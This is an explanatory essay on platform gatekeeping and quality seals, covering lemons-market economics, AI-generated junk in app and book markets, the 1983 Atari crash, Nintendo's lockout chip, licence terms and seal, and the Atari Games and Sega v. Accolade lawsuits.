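# Platform gatekeeping and quality seals, from the Atari crash to AI-generated apps and media

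## Why markets fail when buyers cannot judge quality

A platform gatekeeper is a company that runs a device or an online store and decides which products may reach its customers. Nintendo became one in the United States in 1985, with a games console whose lockout chip blocked cartridges that lacked a matching chip. Apple became one in 2008, when it opened the App Store and began to review each app before customers could get it. A quality seal has a similar purpose but is looser. It is a mark that someone other than the seller puts on a product, or on the seller, to vouch for it. Gatekeepers and seals both exist because people usually pay for a game, an app or a book before they can tell whether it is any good.

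Several gatekeepers have also used their controls to fix prices, exclude rivals or keep a high share of each sale as commission. Since 2023 generative AI has put new strain on these controls by making it very cheap to produce plausible junk, meaning products that look sound before purchase but are poor, copied or deceptive in use. People were already making plenty of such junk by hand. From Atari cartridges to AI-written apps, the question is which controls still work when junk costs almost nothing to make, and how much power they give gatekeepers over honest sellers. A little economics, most of it from the 1970s and early 1980s, is enough to frame that question.

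A shopper can inspect a drinking glass in the shop, but can judge a game only after playing it for some hours. Economists call such products experience goods. Some defects stay hidden even after use. For example, a person can use a flashlight app for years without learning that it passes on her location. Screenshots and free samples help, but the seller chooses them.

### The lemons problem

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the standard account of what happens when buyers cannot judge quality, using the example of used cars ("lemon" is slang for a bad one). The seller knows how good the car is and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. Buyers notice that fewer good cars are for sale, and the price falls further.

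The same thing can happen in an app store. Suppose a good app is worth 10 to a buyer, and its maker needs a price of 7 to stay in business. A junk app is worth 2 and costs its maker 1. (Apps are expensive to write and nearly free to copy, so these costs represent development cost per copy sold.) Buyers cannot tell the apps apart before paying, so they will pay at most what the average app is worth to them.

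With 700 good apps and 300 junk ones, the average app is worth (700 × 10 + 300 × 2) / 1,000 = 7.6. The good makers get more than the 7 they need, so they keep selling. But junk makers also collect 7.6 for an app that cost them 1, and that attracts more of them. Once there are 700 junk apps, the average is worth (700 × 10 + 700 × 2) / 1,400 = 6. The good makers leave, and buyers who see that only junk remains will pay at most 2. The good makers still sell when there are 400 junk apps, but at 420 the average is worth exactly 7, and any more junk makes them leave.

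Each good app had produced a gain of 3, the difference between what it was worth to the buyer and what its maker needed, and that gain disappears for all 700. Buyers who pay 2 for an app worth 2 lose no money. This is why Akerlof counted the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with what cheats take from their customers.

His own numerical example is more extreme. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that at only three quarters of p, so they won't pay p. No cars sell at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Few real markets disappear completely, because buyers usually know something about quality. More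 often, the market shrinks and the goods in it get worse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for Akerlof's Nobel prize, judged the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

### Ways out

Good sellers lose most from the confusion, so they have a reason to spend money on being recognised. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when such spending works. In its example, weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger ones 2, and a unit of schooling costs a weaker worker 1 but a stronger worker only a half. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a set amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else, weaker workers will not bother when that amount is more than 1 unit, and stronger workers will get it when it is less than 2. Any amount in between therefore sorts the workers, even if schooling teaches them nothing. If a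 unit cost both groups a half, any amount that deterred the weaker workers would also deter the stronger ones.

In the app store, polish such as a careful description, a good manual or a handsome demonstration can be a signal of this kind, but only if it costs junk makers much more than good ones. A junk maker who passes for a good one can charge 10 a copy instead of 2, so the polish has to cost the junk maker more than 8 a copy. It also has to cost the good maker less than 3 a copy, or the good maker earns no profit.

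The prospect of future sales also gives sellers a reason not to cheat. Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) compares the one-time gain from passing off a bad product with the future profit a seller loses once customers find out. Honesty is more profitable only if that future profit is larger. The price of a good product therefore has to stay above its cost, because otherwise a seller would have no future profit to lose by cheating.

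Carl Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) gives a formula for the premium. The price must be c + r(c − c₀), where c is the cost of the good product, c₀ is the cost of the junk the seller could pass off in its place, and r is the interest rate over the period before buyers catch on. With costs of 7 and 1 and an r of 20%, the price is 8.2. A newcomer with no reputation must first sell at the junk price of 1, losing 6. The premium of 1.2 in every later period exactly repays that loss at 20% interest. Newcomers have to start this low because at any higher price "fly-by-night" sellers could come in, sell junk once at a profit and leave. When purchases are rare or defects are slow to show, r is large. At an r of 50%, the good app has to sell for 10, which is all it is worth to the buyer, and at any higher r reputation cannot support it.

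Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers tell one another at no cost when a seller cheats, and that the seller cannot start again in the same trade under a new name. Online ratings partly meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet where a new seller account takes minutes to open.

A third party can also judge quality. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, treated certification as the alternative to good sellers leaving the market, and found that it spreads from the best sellers downward. The best sellers lose most by being priced as average, so they certify first. This lowers the average quality of the uncertified sellers, which gives the next best a reason to certify. In the app store, a good maker would pay up to 3 a copy for a certificate that buyers believed.

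A gatekeeper can also keep low-quality products off the market, whereas a certificate leaves uncertified products on sale. The economist Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum standard improves matters in a number of markets where buyers cannot judge quality, but that an industry which sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Shapiro (1983) found in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that even the best standard generally shuts out some items that some consumers would like to buy. In the example, a customer who would knowingly pay 1.50 for a crude app that cost 1 to make can no longer get it. Akerlof had already pointed out a larger problem. He wrote that the private bodies that arise to cure the lemons problem are by nature large, and so "concentrations of power" can develop, "with ill consequences of their own".

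### What cheap generation changes

AI has made junk much cheaper to produce, and it can now write book-length fiction at almost no cost. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds dilution, meaning that the average product's sales fall because the number of products grows faster than spending. In Shapiro's formula, cutting the cost of making junk, c₀, from 1 to 0 raises the price that keeps a good maker honest only from 8.2 to 8.4.

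Volume does far more damage, to gates and certificates as well as to open markets. Suppose that a store checks every app, admits all the good ones and wrongly admits one junk app in ten (a false approval). If makers submit 700 good apps and 700 junk ones, 70 junk apps get through and the average app on sale is worth about 9.3. If junk submissions rise to 7,000, the same check admits 700, the average falls back to 6 and the good makers leave, even though the staff check as well as before. To hold the average steady, they would have to cut false approvals to one junk app in a hundred. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, reach a similar result in a model of academic journals that they extend to app stores and marketplace badges. In their model, as the load of junk grows, a certificate's credibility can survive up to a threshold and then collapse at once.

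AI also weakens polish as a signal, because it saves the most effort for those who were worst at producing it. The best measurements come from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the site's coding jobs. Before large language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would finish the job. After the models arrived, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish. In the paper's simulation of a market without this signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

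In practice, employers relied less on tailored proposals and more on reputation. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) followed the same site after it gave some members an AI proposal writer in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between replies and the worker's reputation score rose by 22%. The study found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs over the following months, so this market did not unravel. But reputation may be a poor replacement. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else employers could see about a worker, reputation included, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also favours workers who already have one.

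A signal may still work but take more effort to produce. In a theoretical model, Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that when imitation gets easier, able people may have to produce much more to stand out, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them. He proposes relying instead on evidence that AI can less easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. For a game or an app, the nearest equivalent is probably having a tester play or use it, which is slow.

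Slowness matters because people check only when they find it worthwhile. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, offers a rule of thumb that inspection is worthwhile when its reliability, times the difference in value between good and bad, exceeds its cost. A good app is worth 8 more than a junk one, so a check with a reliability of 0.5 is worth up to 4. If better imitation cuts the reliability to 0.1, the check is worth only 0.8. Buyers then stop checking and pay the average, which starts Akerlof's loop. Cao's counterexample is the courts, where judges have punished lawyers for filing citations that AI had invented. The penalty raised the stakes, and lawyers kept checking.

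However, AI can also make good apps cheaper to produce. If a good maker needed only 5 instead of 7, the store with 700 good apps and 700 junk ones, where the average app is worth 6, would keep its good makers. Whether a flood of cheap products ruins a market depends on whether the cost of making good products or junk falls faster, and on how much the junk multiplies in the meantime.

### Kinds of junk, and where a store can act

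"AI-made" describes how a product was made, not how good it is. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators who choose between human and AI production, and allows the AI version to be better or worse than the human one. A store that bans AI-made products will lose some good ones and keep all the junk that people make without AI.

Junk covers several kinds of product. A poor product does its advertised job badly. A copied product may work well, but it harms the author of the original. A fraudulent product is not what the seller promised, or does not come from the named seller. A malicious product attacks its user, for instance by stealing passwords. Automated scans work best on malware, counterfeits and apps that do not run, because these break rules that can be written down. Bichler and Gopal put working clones and template apps in a separate class, because these pass validity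 checks and can be sifted only by judging their merit. AI adds to this class in particular, since it can generate any number of working apps that hardly anybody needs.

A store can address these problems at two points. It controls entry by deciding which products may go on sale, and ranking by deciding which of those products customers see first in search results, recommendations and featured places. A store may be strict about one and lax about the other, for example by admitting almost everything but hiding most of it, or by checking every submission but featuring a clone. In the lemons example, buyers respond to the average quality of the apps they come across, so good ranking can keep a store usable even if it carries thousands of junk apps. Ranking mistakes also harm a seller less than a refusal does, but they are harder for the seller to notice or contest.

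Freelancer.com relied mainly on ranking. Any member could bid, up to a monthly limit set by their membership plan, and the average job in the sample that Cui and colleagues studied drew about 51 bids. An algorithm then ranked the bidders for the employer by the number and strength of their past reviews. This kind of ranking can handle any number of bids with little extra work because earlier customers have already judged the bidders. But because it depends on those earlier judgments, it has almost no basis for ranking a new worker or product.

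## The Atari market without a gate, 1977 to 1985

The first big market for home video games had no control over entry. Atari, a California company that the media group Warner Communications had bought in 1976, launched its Video Computer System in 1977 and renamed it the 2600 in 1982. Each game came on a cartridge, a plastic case with a memory chip inside, and the console ran any cartridge because it had no way to check who had made it. Atari relied instead on secrecy, giving outsiders no instructions for programming the console, and for two years its own staff wrote every game.

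### How outsiders got in

In 1979 four of Atari's best programmers left. One of them, David Crane, later recalled a memo that listed cartridge sales by title. The four worked out from it that their games had earned about 60% of Atari's $100 million in cartridge sales for one year. Crane's salary was $20,000, and Atari did not credit its programmers on the box. When they asked for credit and a share of the money, the chief executive, Ray Kassar, told them (by Crane's account) that they mattered no more than the people who packed the cartridges. They founded Activision, the first company to publish games for a console it did not make.

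Atari sued for trademark violation and theft of trade secrets but failed to get a court order stopping Activision's sales. *The Great Market Crash*, a fan's history by Stilphen that quotes many of the people involved, dates the settlement to 1982. Activision took a long-term licence, reportedly for a fixed royalty, which gave Atari some money but no control over what Activision published.

Another group of Atari staff had already left to found Imagic, and an engineer named Jerry Lawson had worked out how the 2600 functioned and was selling a programming manual. In a podcast interview, the Video Game History Foundation's *Ep. 14*, industry historian Alex Smith mentioned one such manual priced at around $20,000. A manual explained the console's commands but not how to make a good game with them. Atari had designed the machine to play *Pong* and *Tank*, with four or five moving objects on the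 screen, and few programmers could get much more out of it.

The money attracted companies anyway. *A Competitive Assessment of the U.S. Video Game Industry* (Watkins, 1984), written for the US International Trade Commission, put American spending on video games, including arcade machines, at $215 million in 1978 and $3.7 billion in 1982. Toy, record and film companies were losing sales to games, so they entered the business themselves. The journalist Danny Goodman thought the Summer Consumer Electronics Show of June 1982 should have been called the Summer Video Games Show. About 100 games were on sale for the 2600 that month, and more than 400 by December. Quaker Oats owned a games publisher, and a dog-food brand gave away a game about its product.

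Some of the outsiders made better games than Atari. Activision's jungle adventure *Pitfall!* (1982) sold more than four million copies. Atari's adventure game that Christmas, *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, was so hard to follow that the company sent puzzled customers a free solution.

### Twice as many cartridges as buyers

In 1980 and 1981 publishers could not make cartridges fast enough, and shops learned to expect only part of what they ordered. Smith describes how a retailer who could sell 200,000 copies would order 400,000, or place the same order with two distributors. According to Stilphen, Atari made matters worse by requiring distributors to place all their 1982 orders in advance. Mattel, with about 15% of the market, received orders worth around a billion dollars. Its games president told Smith that everyone knew the number was too high, but nobody knew the right one. New cartridges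 took about three months to make, so a publisher that guessed too low could not make more in time for the season.

Atari also failed to match payments to orders. A shop that had not paid for its last delivery probably still had the cartridges on its shelves, but Atari could not tell from its accounts which shops had not paid, and it kept shipping.

Activision's Jim Levy had expected Americans to buy about 60 million cartridges in 1982, and Smith gives the same figure for actual sales. Atari alone made roughly 60 million, as if it had no competitors. Levy counted at least fifty other publishers, each making between one and two million. Together, Atari and these publishers made about twice as many cartridges as the market could absorb, and perhaps more.

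In August 1982, some people at Atari noticed the warehouses filling. On 1 November the company cancelled its contracts with some 130 to 140 distributors and kept only a few. The dropped distributors began returning unsold stock, which Atari had to buy back. New orders stopped at Thanksgiving. On 8 December Warner told investors to expect growth of 10 to 15% for the quarter instead of the 50% it had forecast. Warner's shares collapsed, and Imagic called off the public share sale it had planned for two days later.

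Shops had held their prices through Christmas, but in January they wanted refunds. The small publishers had no cash to pay them, and many closed. Atari could have taken its cartridges back and destroyed them, but Kassar, who came from marketing, believed they would eventually sell because of the Atari name. Liquidators bought the failed companies' stock for very little, and games that had cost $30 or more turned up in bins at $5.

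Most players were children, and most buyers were their parents. A parent could buy one new game for $35 to $40, or fill a bag from the discount bin for less. So even the publishers of good games could not sell them for enough to fund the next one, and few could borrow enough to wait for the bins to empty. Activision sold shares in 1983 and then lost money for four years. Warner, whose low share price had made it a takeover target for Rupert Murdoch, sold Atari's consumer business in July 1984.

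### How far sales fell

The usual account is that sales fell from $3.2 billion in 1983 to $100 million in 1985. Smith traced the first figure to the Electronic Industries Association, the trade body behind the electronics show, and the second to Nintendo, which used it in the late 1980s, when it had some reason to make the slump it had ended look deep. No one was tracking the market in 1985. Smith and Ethan Johnson searched newspapers and trade magazines of the time and concluded that $200 million was more likely for that year.

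The peak is uncertain too. Gellene (1988), in the Los Angeles Times, gave $3 billion for 1982 and $2 billion for 1983.

| Year | US sales | What it covers, and who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $215 million | All video games, with arcade machines (Watkins) |
| 1982 | $3.7 billion | All video games, with arcade machines (Watkins) |
| 1982 | $3 billion | Home games (Gellene) |
| 1983 | $3.2 billion | Home games, trade association (Smith) |
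| 1983 | $2 billion | Home games (Gellene) |
| 1985 | $100 million | Home games, Nintendo's figure (Gellene) |
| 1985 | About $200 million | Home games, from press reports (Smith) |
| 1986 | $430 million | Home games (Gellene) |
| 1987 | $1.1 billion | Home games (Gellene) |

The lower figure for 1983, $2 billion, seems more plausible. Smith counts 75 million cartridges sold that year. Suppose that shops also sold 8 million consoles, as many as in 1982, at $150 each. A total of $3.2 billion would then leave about $27 per cartridge, which is close to full price in a year when shops were selling cartridges from $5 bins. A total of $2 billion would leave about $11. If shops sold fewer consoles, the $3.2 billion figure looks even less likely.

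People bought more cartridges in the first year of the crash than in the last year of the boom, but paid far less for them. Sales rose from 60 million in 1982 to 75 million in 1983, then fell to about 20 million in 1985. *VCS Market 'Healthy as Hell' According to Atari Exec* (1983), a trade newsletter's story from that summer, reported a claim by Atari's head of marketing that April's cartridge sales were up 10% on the year before, which may well have been true. By October, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Video games blinking out*, Atari had lost more than $500 million that year and Mattel had lost $156 million in a single quarter.

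### Did bad games do it?

Many accounts blame the crash on bad games. The University of Houston's radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity* calls a flood of poor games the "biggest culprit" and cites one made to advertise Kool-Aid. The Strong National Museum of Play's *What Video Game Crash* blames the scores of outside developers who rushed out badly designed titles. Smith, who has interviewed executives from Atari, Mattel and Coleco, thinks the main problem was the supply chain. He argues that even if every game had been brilliant, there would still have been twice as many cartridges as people could buy.

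The order of events supports Smith. One programmer wrote Atari's *E.T.*, the most notorious bad game, in five and a half weeks so that it would be in shops for Christmas 1982. It had been on sale for two or three weeks when Warner made its announcement, but Atari's warehouses had been filling since August. Atari's records show net sales of 2.9 million copies in 1982 and minus 600,000 in 1983, because shops returned more than they bought. Stilphen says the company made at most 5 million, so at most about 2.7 million were left over, less than 5% of a surplus of some 60 million cartridges.

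Atari's crude version of the arcade game *Pac-Man*, released earlier in 1982, may have done more harm, although it sold about 7.9 million copies that year and shops did not return it in large numbers. According to Smith, Atari's former lawyer Skip Paul thought it was the last time the public bought a game because Atari's name was on the box. If so, Atari lost its reputation just before it needed it. But Smith's account is secondhand, and the sales figures cannot confirm Paul's view.

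The bargain bins partly fit Akerlof's lemons problem, since parents who could not tell a good game from a bad one had little reason to pay $40. But in Akerlof's market the price falls because the average product gets worse, whereas cartridge prices fell because shops had to clear their shelves. By 1984 the bins held good games as well. Better information would have helped Activision somewhat, but it would not have removed the surplus cartridges.

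Cheap home computers also drew players away. Commodore cut the price of its Commodore 64 to $300 in June 1983, and some shops sold it for $199. It played better games than the 2600 and had other uses. But the deepest price cuts came six months after Atari's orders stopped, so computers better explain the console market's slow recovery than its fall. Watkins found that American spending on games in the first half of 1983 was 27% lower than a year earlier, yet producers had increased investment by 73% and hired more workers to make cartridges and home computers.

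Economic historians put more weight on the hardware. Jörnmark, Axelsson and Ernkvist (2005), in *Wherever Hardware, There'll be Games*, argue that the industry grows by moving to new machines, and that companies tied to an old one suffer when it stagnates. Most American games companies left the business after 1983. Those that survived had moved to other kinds of machine where games were still selling, which suggests that people had tired of old consoles at full price more than of games. Outside publishers also could not have caused an earlier glut, in 1977, because those consoles had their games built in.

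Europe offers fairly good evidence that open entry does not ruin a games market by itself. Home computers were the main games machines there, and anyone could publish for them. Many poor games came out, but there was no crash on the American scale. Publishers sold many of their games on cassettes, which they could copy in small batches, so a flop did not leave them with a large stock of unsold memory-chip cartridges. Japan is weaker evidence. Jörnmark and colleagues note that Japanese companies suffered less from the crash, and Nintendo's new console soon led the market there. But Japan had no comparable stock of unsold cartridges in 1983, and its market differed in so many other ways that its success cannot settle whether a gate would have saved Atari.

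Nintendo drew a simpler conclusion. In 1986 its president, Hiroshi Yamauchi, said that Atari had collapsed because it gave outside developers too much freedom and rubbish games swamped the market. He was at least partly right about the freedom. With fifty publishers each guessing at demand, nobody could limit the total, and a gatekeeper could have. But Atari made enough cartridges to supply the whole market on its own, and its two most criticised games were its own work. A gate that Atari controlled would have kept out Activision before it kept out *E.T.*

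It is also impossible to tell from the crash how much damage poor quality does by itself, because the surplus and the bad games arrived in the same year. Nintendo's rules dealt with both. Gellene reported in 1988 that each licensed developer could release only five new games a year, a limit that would prevent a glut even if every game were good. Nintendo also had good timing. Smith estimates that the old cartridges took about two years to clear, and that American shops had room for new games again only in late 1985, just as Nintendo's console went on sale.

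## Nintendo's chip, licence and seal, 1985 to 1994

When Nintendo brought its console to the United States in 1985 as the Nintendo Entertainment System, or NES, it built in the control over games that Atari had lacked. Every console and every approved cartridge contained a chip running a program called 10NES. A publisher without the chip could not sell a working game, so Nintendo could set conditions for its approval. Some conditions concerned the quality of games, while others mainly protected Nintendo from competitors.

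### The lock and the key

Judge Rader (1992), in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.*, called the chip in the console a lock and the chip in the cartridge a key. Patent Arcade's *Atari v. Nintendo* explains that the two chips exchanged synchronised streams of coded data. Both ran the same program, so each could compute what the other should be sending. The console's chip also controlled the reset signal. While the streams matched, the game ran normally. If they differed, or if the cartridge had no chip, the lock restarted the console about once a second and the screen blinked. Dirty contacts could also interrupt the exchange, so the console sometimes rejected genuine games.

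The chip tested only whether a cartridge carried Nintendo's key, so a game's quality made no difference to whether it ran. Any effect on quality had to come from what Nintendo required before it supplied the key.

### The licence

The main terms of Nintendo's licence are in the court record, because Atari Games took a licence in December 1987 and later fought Nintendo over it. (Atari Games was the old Atari's arcade business, by then unconnected with Atari Corp., which made home computers and consoles.) Under the licence, Nintendo put the publisher's finished game on cartridges containing the chip and sold them to the publisher, who marketed them. No licensee could release more than five new NES games a year. For two years after a game's first sale, the licensee could not offer it, or anything derived from it, for any other home console or home computer.

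According to the *PONG* chapter of *Invisible Engines* (Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee, 2006), Nintendo charged a 20% royalty and set the selling price of games. Licensees had to order cartridges in advance, so Nintendo knew how many copies of each game were coming, which nobody had known in 1982.

Nintendo's smallest permitted order was 10,000 cartridges, according to GamesRadar's *The Top 7... Nintendo mistakes*, a games-press article that is the best available source for the figure. The article adds that publishers had to submit their games, artwork and advertisements for approval, and that Nintendo could censor anything it wanted. Nintendo had a commercial reason to care about content. Before the crash, some publishers had tried to stand out in the crowded market with sexual games, which caused a public outcry, according to the legal historian Julien Mailland in *How Nintendo Bled Atari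 Games to Death*.

At five games a year each, the fifty or so publishers of 1982 could have released at most 250, fewer than the Atari 2600 gained in the second half of that year. The limit also gave publishers a reason to choose carefully, because each bad game took the place of a possible good one. But such a limit only works if a publisher cannot get round it by opening a second account. Nintendo could enforce it because it signed up licensees one at a time. It made exceptions for publishers with a good record, later allowing Acclaim and Konami, two of the most successful, five more games a year each.

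### Prepaid cartridges as a deposit

Histories of Nintendo generally say that licensees paid for their cartridges before delivery. Even if some paid later, they had bought the stock and bore the loss on unsold copies, so an order worked like a deposit that they got back only by selling the game.

Suppose Nintendo charges a publisher $12 a cartridge, including the royalty, and the publisher sells to shops at $25. The minimum order of 10,000 cartridges costs $120,000. A good game sells out and brings in $250,000, a gain of $130,000. A bad game sells 3,000 copies before players warn one another and shops stop ordering. It brings in $75,000, and the publisher loses $45,000. If the publisher had paid Nintendo only for the copies that sold, the same bad game would have earned $39,000. The $84,000 difference is the cost of the 7,000 unsold cartridges.

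These figures leave out the cost of writing the game. A publisher paying on sale would profit from any bad game that cost less than $39,000 to write, while one paying in advance would lose $45,000 even if the game cost nothing to write. A publisher that could not tell whether its game was good would need better than about a one-in-four chance of a hit to make the order worthwhile. The deposit also affects the fly-by-night seller in Shapiro's model, who has no reputation to lose but must put up the money before selling the first copy.

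However, a deposit penalises games that do not sell, and these are not always bad games. The publisher of a game like Atari's poor but popular *Pac-Man* would have got its money back. An original game that players were slow to discover would have cost its publisher as much as a bad game that did not sell. The minimum order also excludes anyone without $120,000, however good their game.

Publishers had risked money on stock before, and in 1982 that risk had not stopped them from making far too many cartridges. Under Nintendo's licence, however, one company saw all the orders and could refuse some. The deposit probably discouraged publishers who knew that their game was poor, but the count of orders and the limit on titles mattered more when all the publishers were too optimistic at once.

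### What the gold seal promised

Nintendo presented these controls to buyers as a promise, marked by a round gold seal on the box. On early boxes, Nintendo stated beside the seal that it had "approved and guaranteed the quality of this product". In a later version, it said that it had reviewed the product against its standards for "excellence in workmanship, reliability and entertainment value". It also told buyers to choose only games and accessories with the seal, to be sure that they would work with the console.

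Nintendo could vouch for workmanship, reliability and compatibility, since it made the cartridges and the machine they ran on. Its claim about entertainment value was much weaker. The seal had no grades, so it could not help a parent choose between two licensed games. It was also on some very poor games, such as Bandai's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (1989), which regularly appears in lists of the console's worst.

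Websites later bought their seals from outside certifiers. Nintendo issued its own seal with the licence and earned money on every cartridge that carried it, so it was not a disinterested judge. For games, the seal mostly showed that the cartridge was licensed, which the chip would also have shown at home, but buyers could see the seal before paying. Nintendo later dropped the words "of Quality" from the seal's name.

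### Scarce cartridges and fixed prices

Because Nintendo made the cartridges, it also decided how many each licensee got. When memory chips ran short in 1988, licensees complained that Nintendo filled only part of their orders. Nintendo published games of its own, so it was rationing cartridges to its competitors. Its own games ran short that year too, and it is unclear whether Nintendo favoured them.

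The evidence about Nintendo's treatment of shops is better. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, investigated with the attorneys general of New York and Maryland. New York's attorney general said federal authorities had not joined such a case in more than ten years, according to The Seattle Times' *Nintendo Price-Fixing Case Settled* (1991). The Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Agrees to Settle FTC Charges* (1991) reports allegations that Nintendo made shops keep the basic console at $99.99 or more and threatened to slow deliveries to those that undercut its prices by as little as 6 cents. The FTC said Nintendo sent fewer games and consoles to shops that resisted, gave them harsher credit terms, and pressed dealers to inform on others who discounted. The FTC put Nintendo's share of home video game sales in 1989 at more than 80%, so few toy shops could afford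 to lose it as a supplier.

Nintendo denied breaking the law but settled in April 1991. The other states had joined by June, and Judge Sweet approved the states' agreement that October in *States of NY and Md. v. Nintendo of America, Inc.* (1991). Nintendo paid the states $4.75 million and gave console buyers coupons for $5 off a game cartridge. For five years it could not pressure shops over prices or drop a dealer because of them. It also had to tell all retailers that they could set their own prices. The FTC's proposed order added no punishment beyond this, according to MuckRock's *The People Versus Mario*.

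The states estimated that a console would have cost no less than $94.95 without the alleged scheme, so each buyer had overpaid by at most about $5. About 21 million people had bought one in the period, so the total overcharge was at most about $106 million. Just over 5 million of them qualified for coupons, which were worth about $25 million if all were used. Customers could use the coupons only to buy more games for Nintendo's console, which also made Nintendo money. The settlement was cheap for Nintendo if the allegations were true, but the states doubted that they could prove damages, and Sweet called the merits of their case debatable.

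### Breaking the lock

Atari Games had begun trying to copy the 10NES in 1986, before it took a licence. Its engineers monitored the signals between the chips but could not make sense of them. They then dissolved the chips layer by layer and studied them under a microscope, but this also failed. In early 1988, when the company was already a licensee, its lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for a copy of the program, falsely saying that Nintendo was suing Atari Games and that the company needed the copy for its defence. The engineers used the program to correct their transcription of the chip and wrote their own key, which they called Rabbit. Atari Games then sold NES cartridges, including *Tetris* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, without Nintendo's approval under the brand name Tengen.

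Atari Games sued Nintendo in December 1988 for monopolising the market, and Nintendo sued back over the copied program in November 1989. In March 1991 a federal judge ordered Atari Games to stop selling the cartridges and to recall those already in shops, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals* reported. The Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order in September 1992.

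Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so Atari Games was free to make a key that opened the console. However, Nintendo had chosen an arbitrary data stream for its lock from the many it could have used, so Rader held that copyright probably covered the program that produced it. Rader also saw signs of copying in features of Rabbit that no key needed. Rabbit shut itself down after a wrong message, as Nintendo's chip did, and it contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own chip in 1987.

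He also ruled that peeling a chip and copying its code to understand it is fair use, a legal exception to copyright. But the exception covers only people who hold a lawful copy, and Atari Games had lied to get a copy of the code from the Copyright Office.

The company also argued in its defence that Nintendo was misusing its copyright to force terms such as two-year exclusivity on publishers. The lower court had not been persuaded that these terms restrained licensees' creativity. Rader left open whether the terms were a misuse of copyright, because a party that has behaved dishonestly cannot use this kind of defence.

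Other challengers did no better. When Nintendo altered the chip in new consoles, some unlicensed cartridges stopped working. American Video Entertainment, one of the companies affected, filed a $105 million antitrust suit in January 1991, according to an Associated Press story on the fan site NES World. Atari Corp. filed a separate monopoly suit, and a San Francisco jury found for Nintendo. The FTC closed a two-year monopoly investigation in 1992 without taking action. The Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1992) reported both the verdict and the FTC's decision, but relied on Nintendo's account. Atari Games settled with Nintendo in 1994.

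### Sega v. Accolade

Sega, another Japanese company, launched its Genesis console in the United States in 1989. Its licence also made Sega the only manufacturer of a publisher's cartridges. For that reason the publisher Accolade, which two of Activision's founders had started, broke off licence talks and worked out for itself how the console operated. As Judge Reinhardt (1992) describes in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Accolade bought a console and three Sega games, translated the games' code into human-readable form, and looked for what the three had in common. It wrote up the results in a manual, which its programmers used to adapt Accolade's own games to the console.

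Sega, worried about counterfeiters in Taiwan, then added a check to new consoles. The console searched each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A in a particular place. If it found them, the game ran, and the screen displayed "PRODUCED BY OR UNDER LICENSE FROM SEGA ENTERPRISES LTD" for about three seconds. In January 1991 Accolade saw a new console at a trade show and found that its game *Ishido* would not run. Its engineers had already noticed 20 to 25 bytes of code that every Sega game contained for no apparent reason, and they added this code to Accolade's games, which were at least 500,000 bytes long. The games now worked, but each one opened with a false statement that Sega had made or licensed it.

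Sega sued for copyright and trademark infringement, and in April 1992 it won an order stopping Accolade's sales, which the appeals court lifted in August. Reinhardt held that taking a program apart is fair use when it is the only way to learn the parts that copyright does not protect and the person has a legitimate reason to learn them. Accolade's work had also brought more independently written games to the console, which he thought was the kind of growth that copyright exists to encourage.

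He held that a rival may use the code, even though it displays a false message, when it knows of no other way into the console. Sega had shown the trial judge two cartridges that ran without displaying the message, at an extra cost of about 50 cents each, but would not let Accolade's engineers see how they worked. Because the same code unlocked the console and triggered the message, any rival that lawfully used the code also displayed the message, which was then no longer a reliable sign that Sega had licensed the game.

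Accolade and Atari Games both found ways to make their cartridges run on another company's locked console. Accolade won in court because it had studied cartridges it had bought and copied very little. The two rulings gave outsiders a lawful way to make games for a closed console, but Accolade itself took a licence from Sega in 1993. Makers of later consoles continued to lock them, and three companies now dominate the industry. *Game Over for Walled Gardens* (Gebhard-Koenigstein, 2025) argues that antitrust law is a poor tool for opening their consoles because no single company has a monopoly, and proposes legislation instead.

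### How the terms loosened

Around 1990, Nintendo stopped setting the retail prices of games, dropped the two-year exclusivity and let publishers make their own cartridges, but it kept the chip and the royalty. Evans and colleagues attribute these changes to the FTC's scrutiny, which is plausible because a competition authority would question the practices that Nintendo changed.

Competition from Sega must have mattered as well. Publishers lost few sales by promising not to sell a game for other consoles when Nintendo had nearly all the customers, as it did in 1987, when its share was about 90%. By 1991 Sega's Genesis had outsold Nintendo's newer console, the Super NES, by four to one, though the Super NES had only just reached American shops. Exclusivity now meant giving up many customers, and Nintendo would have had to drop it or lose publishers. Both pressures arrived within about two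 years, so the evidence does not show how much each one mattered.

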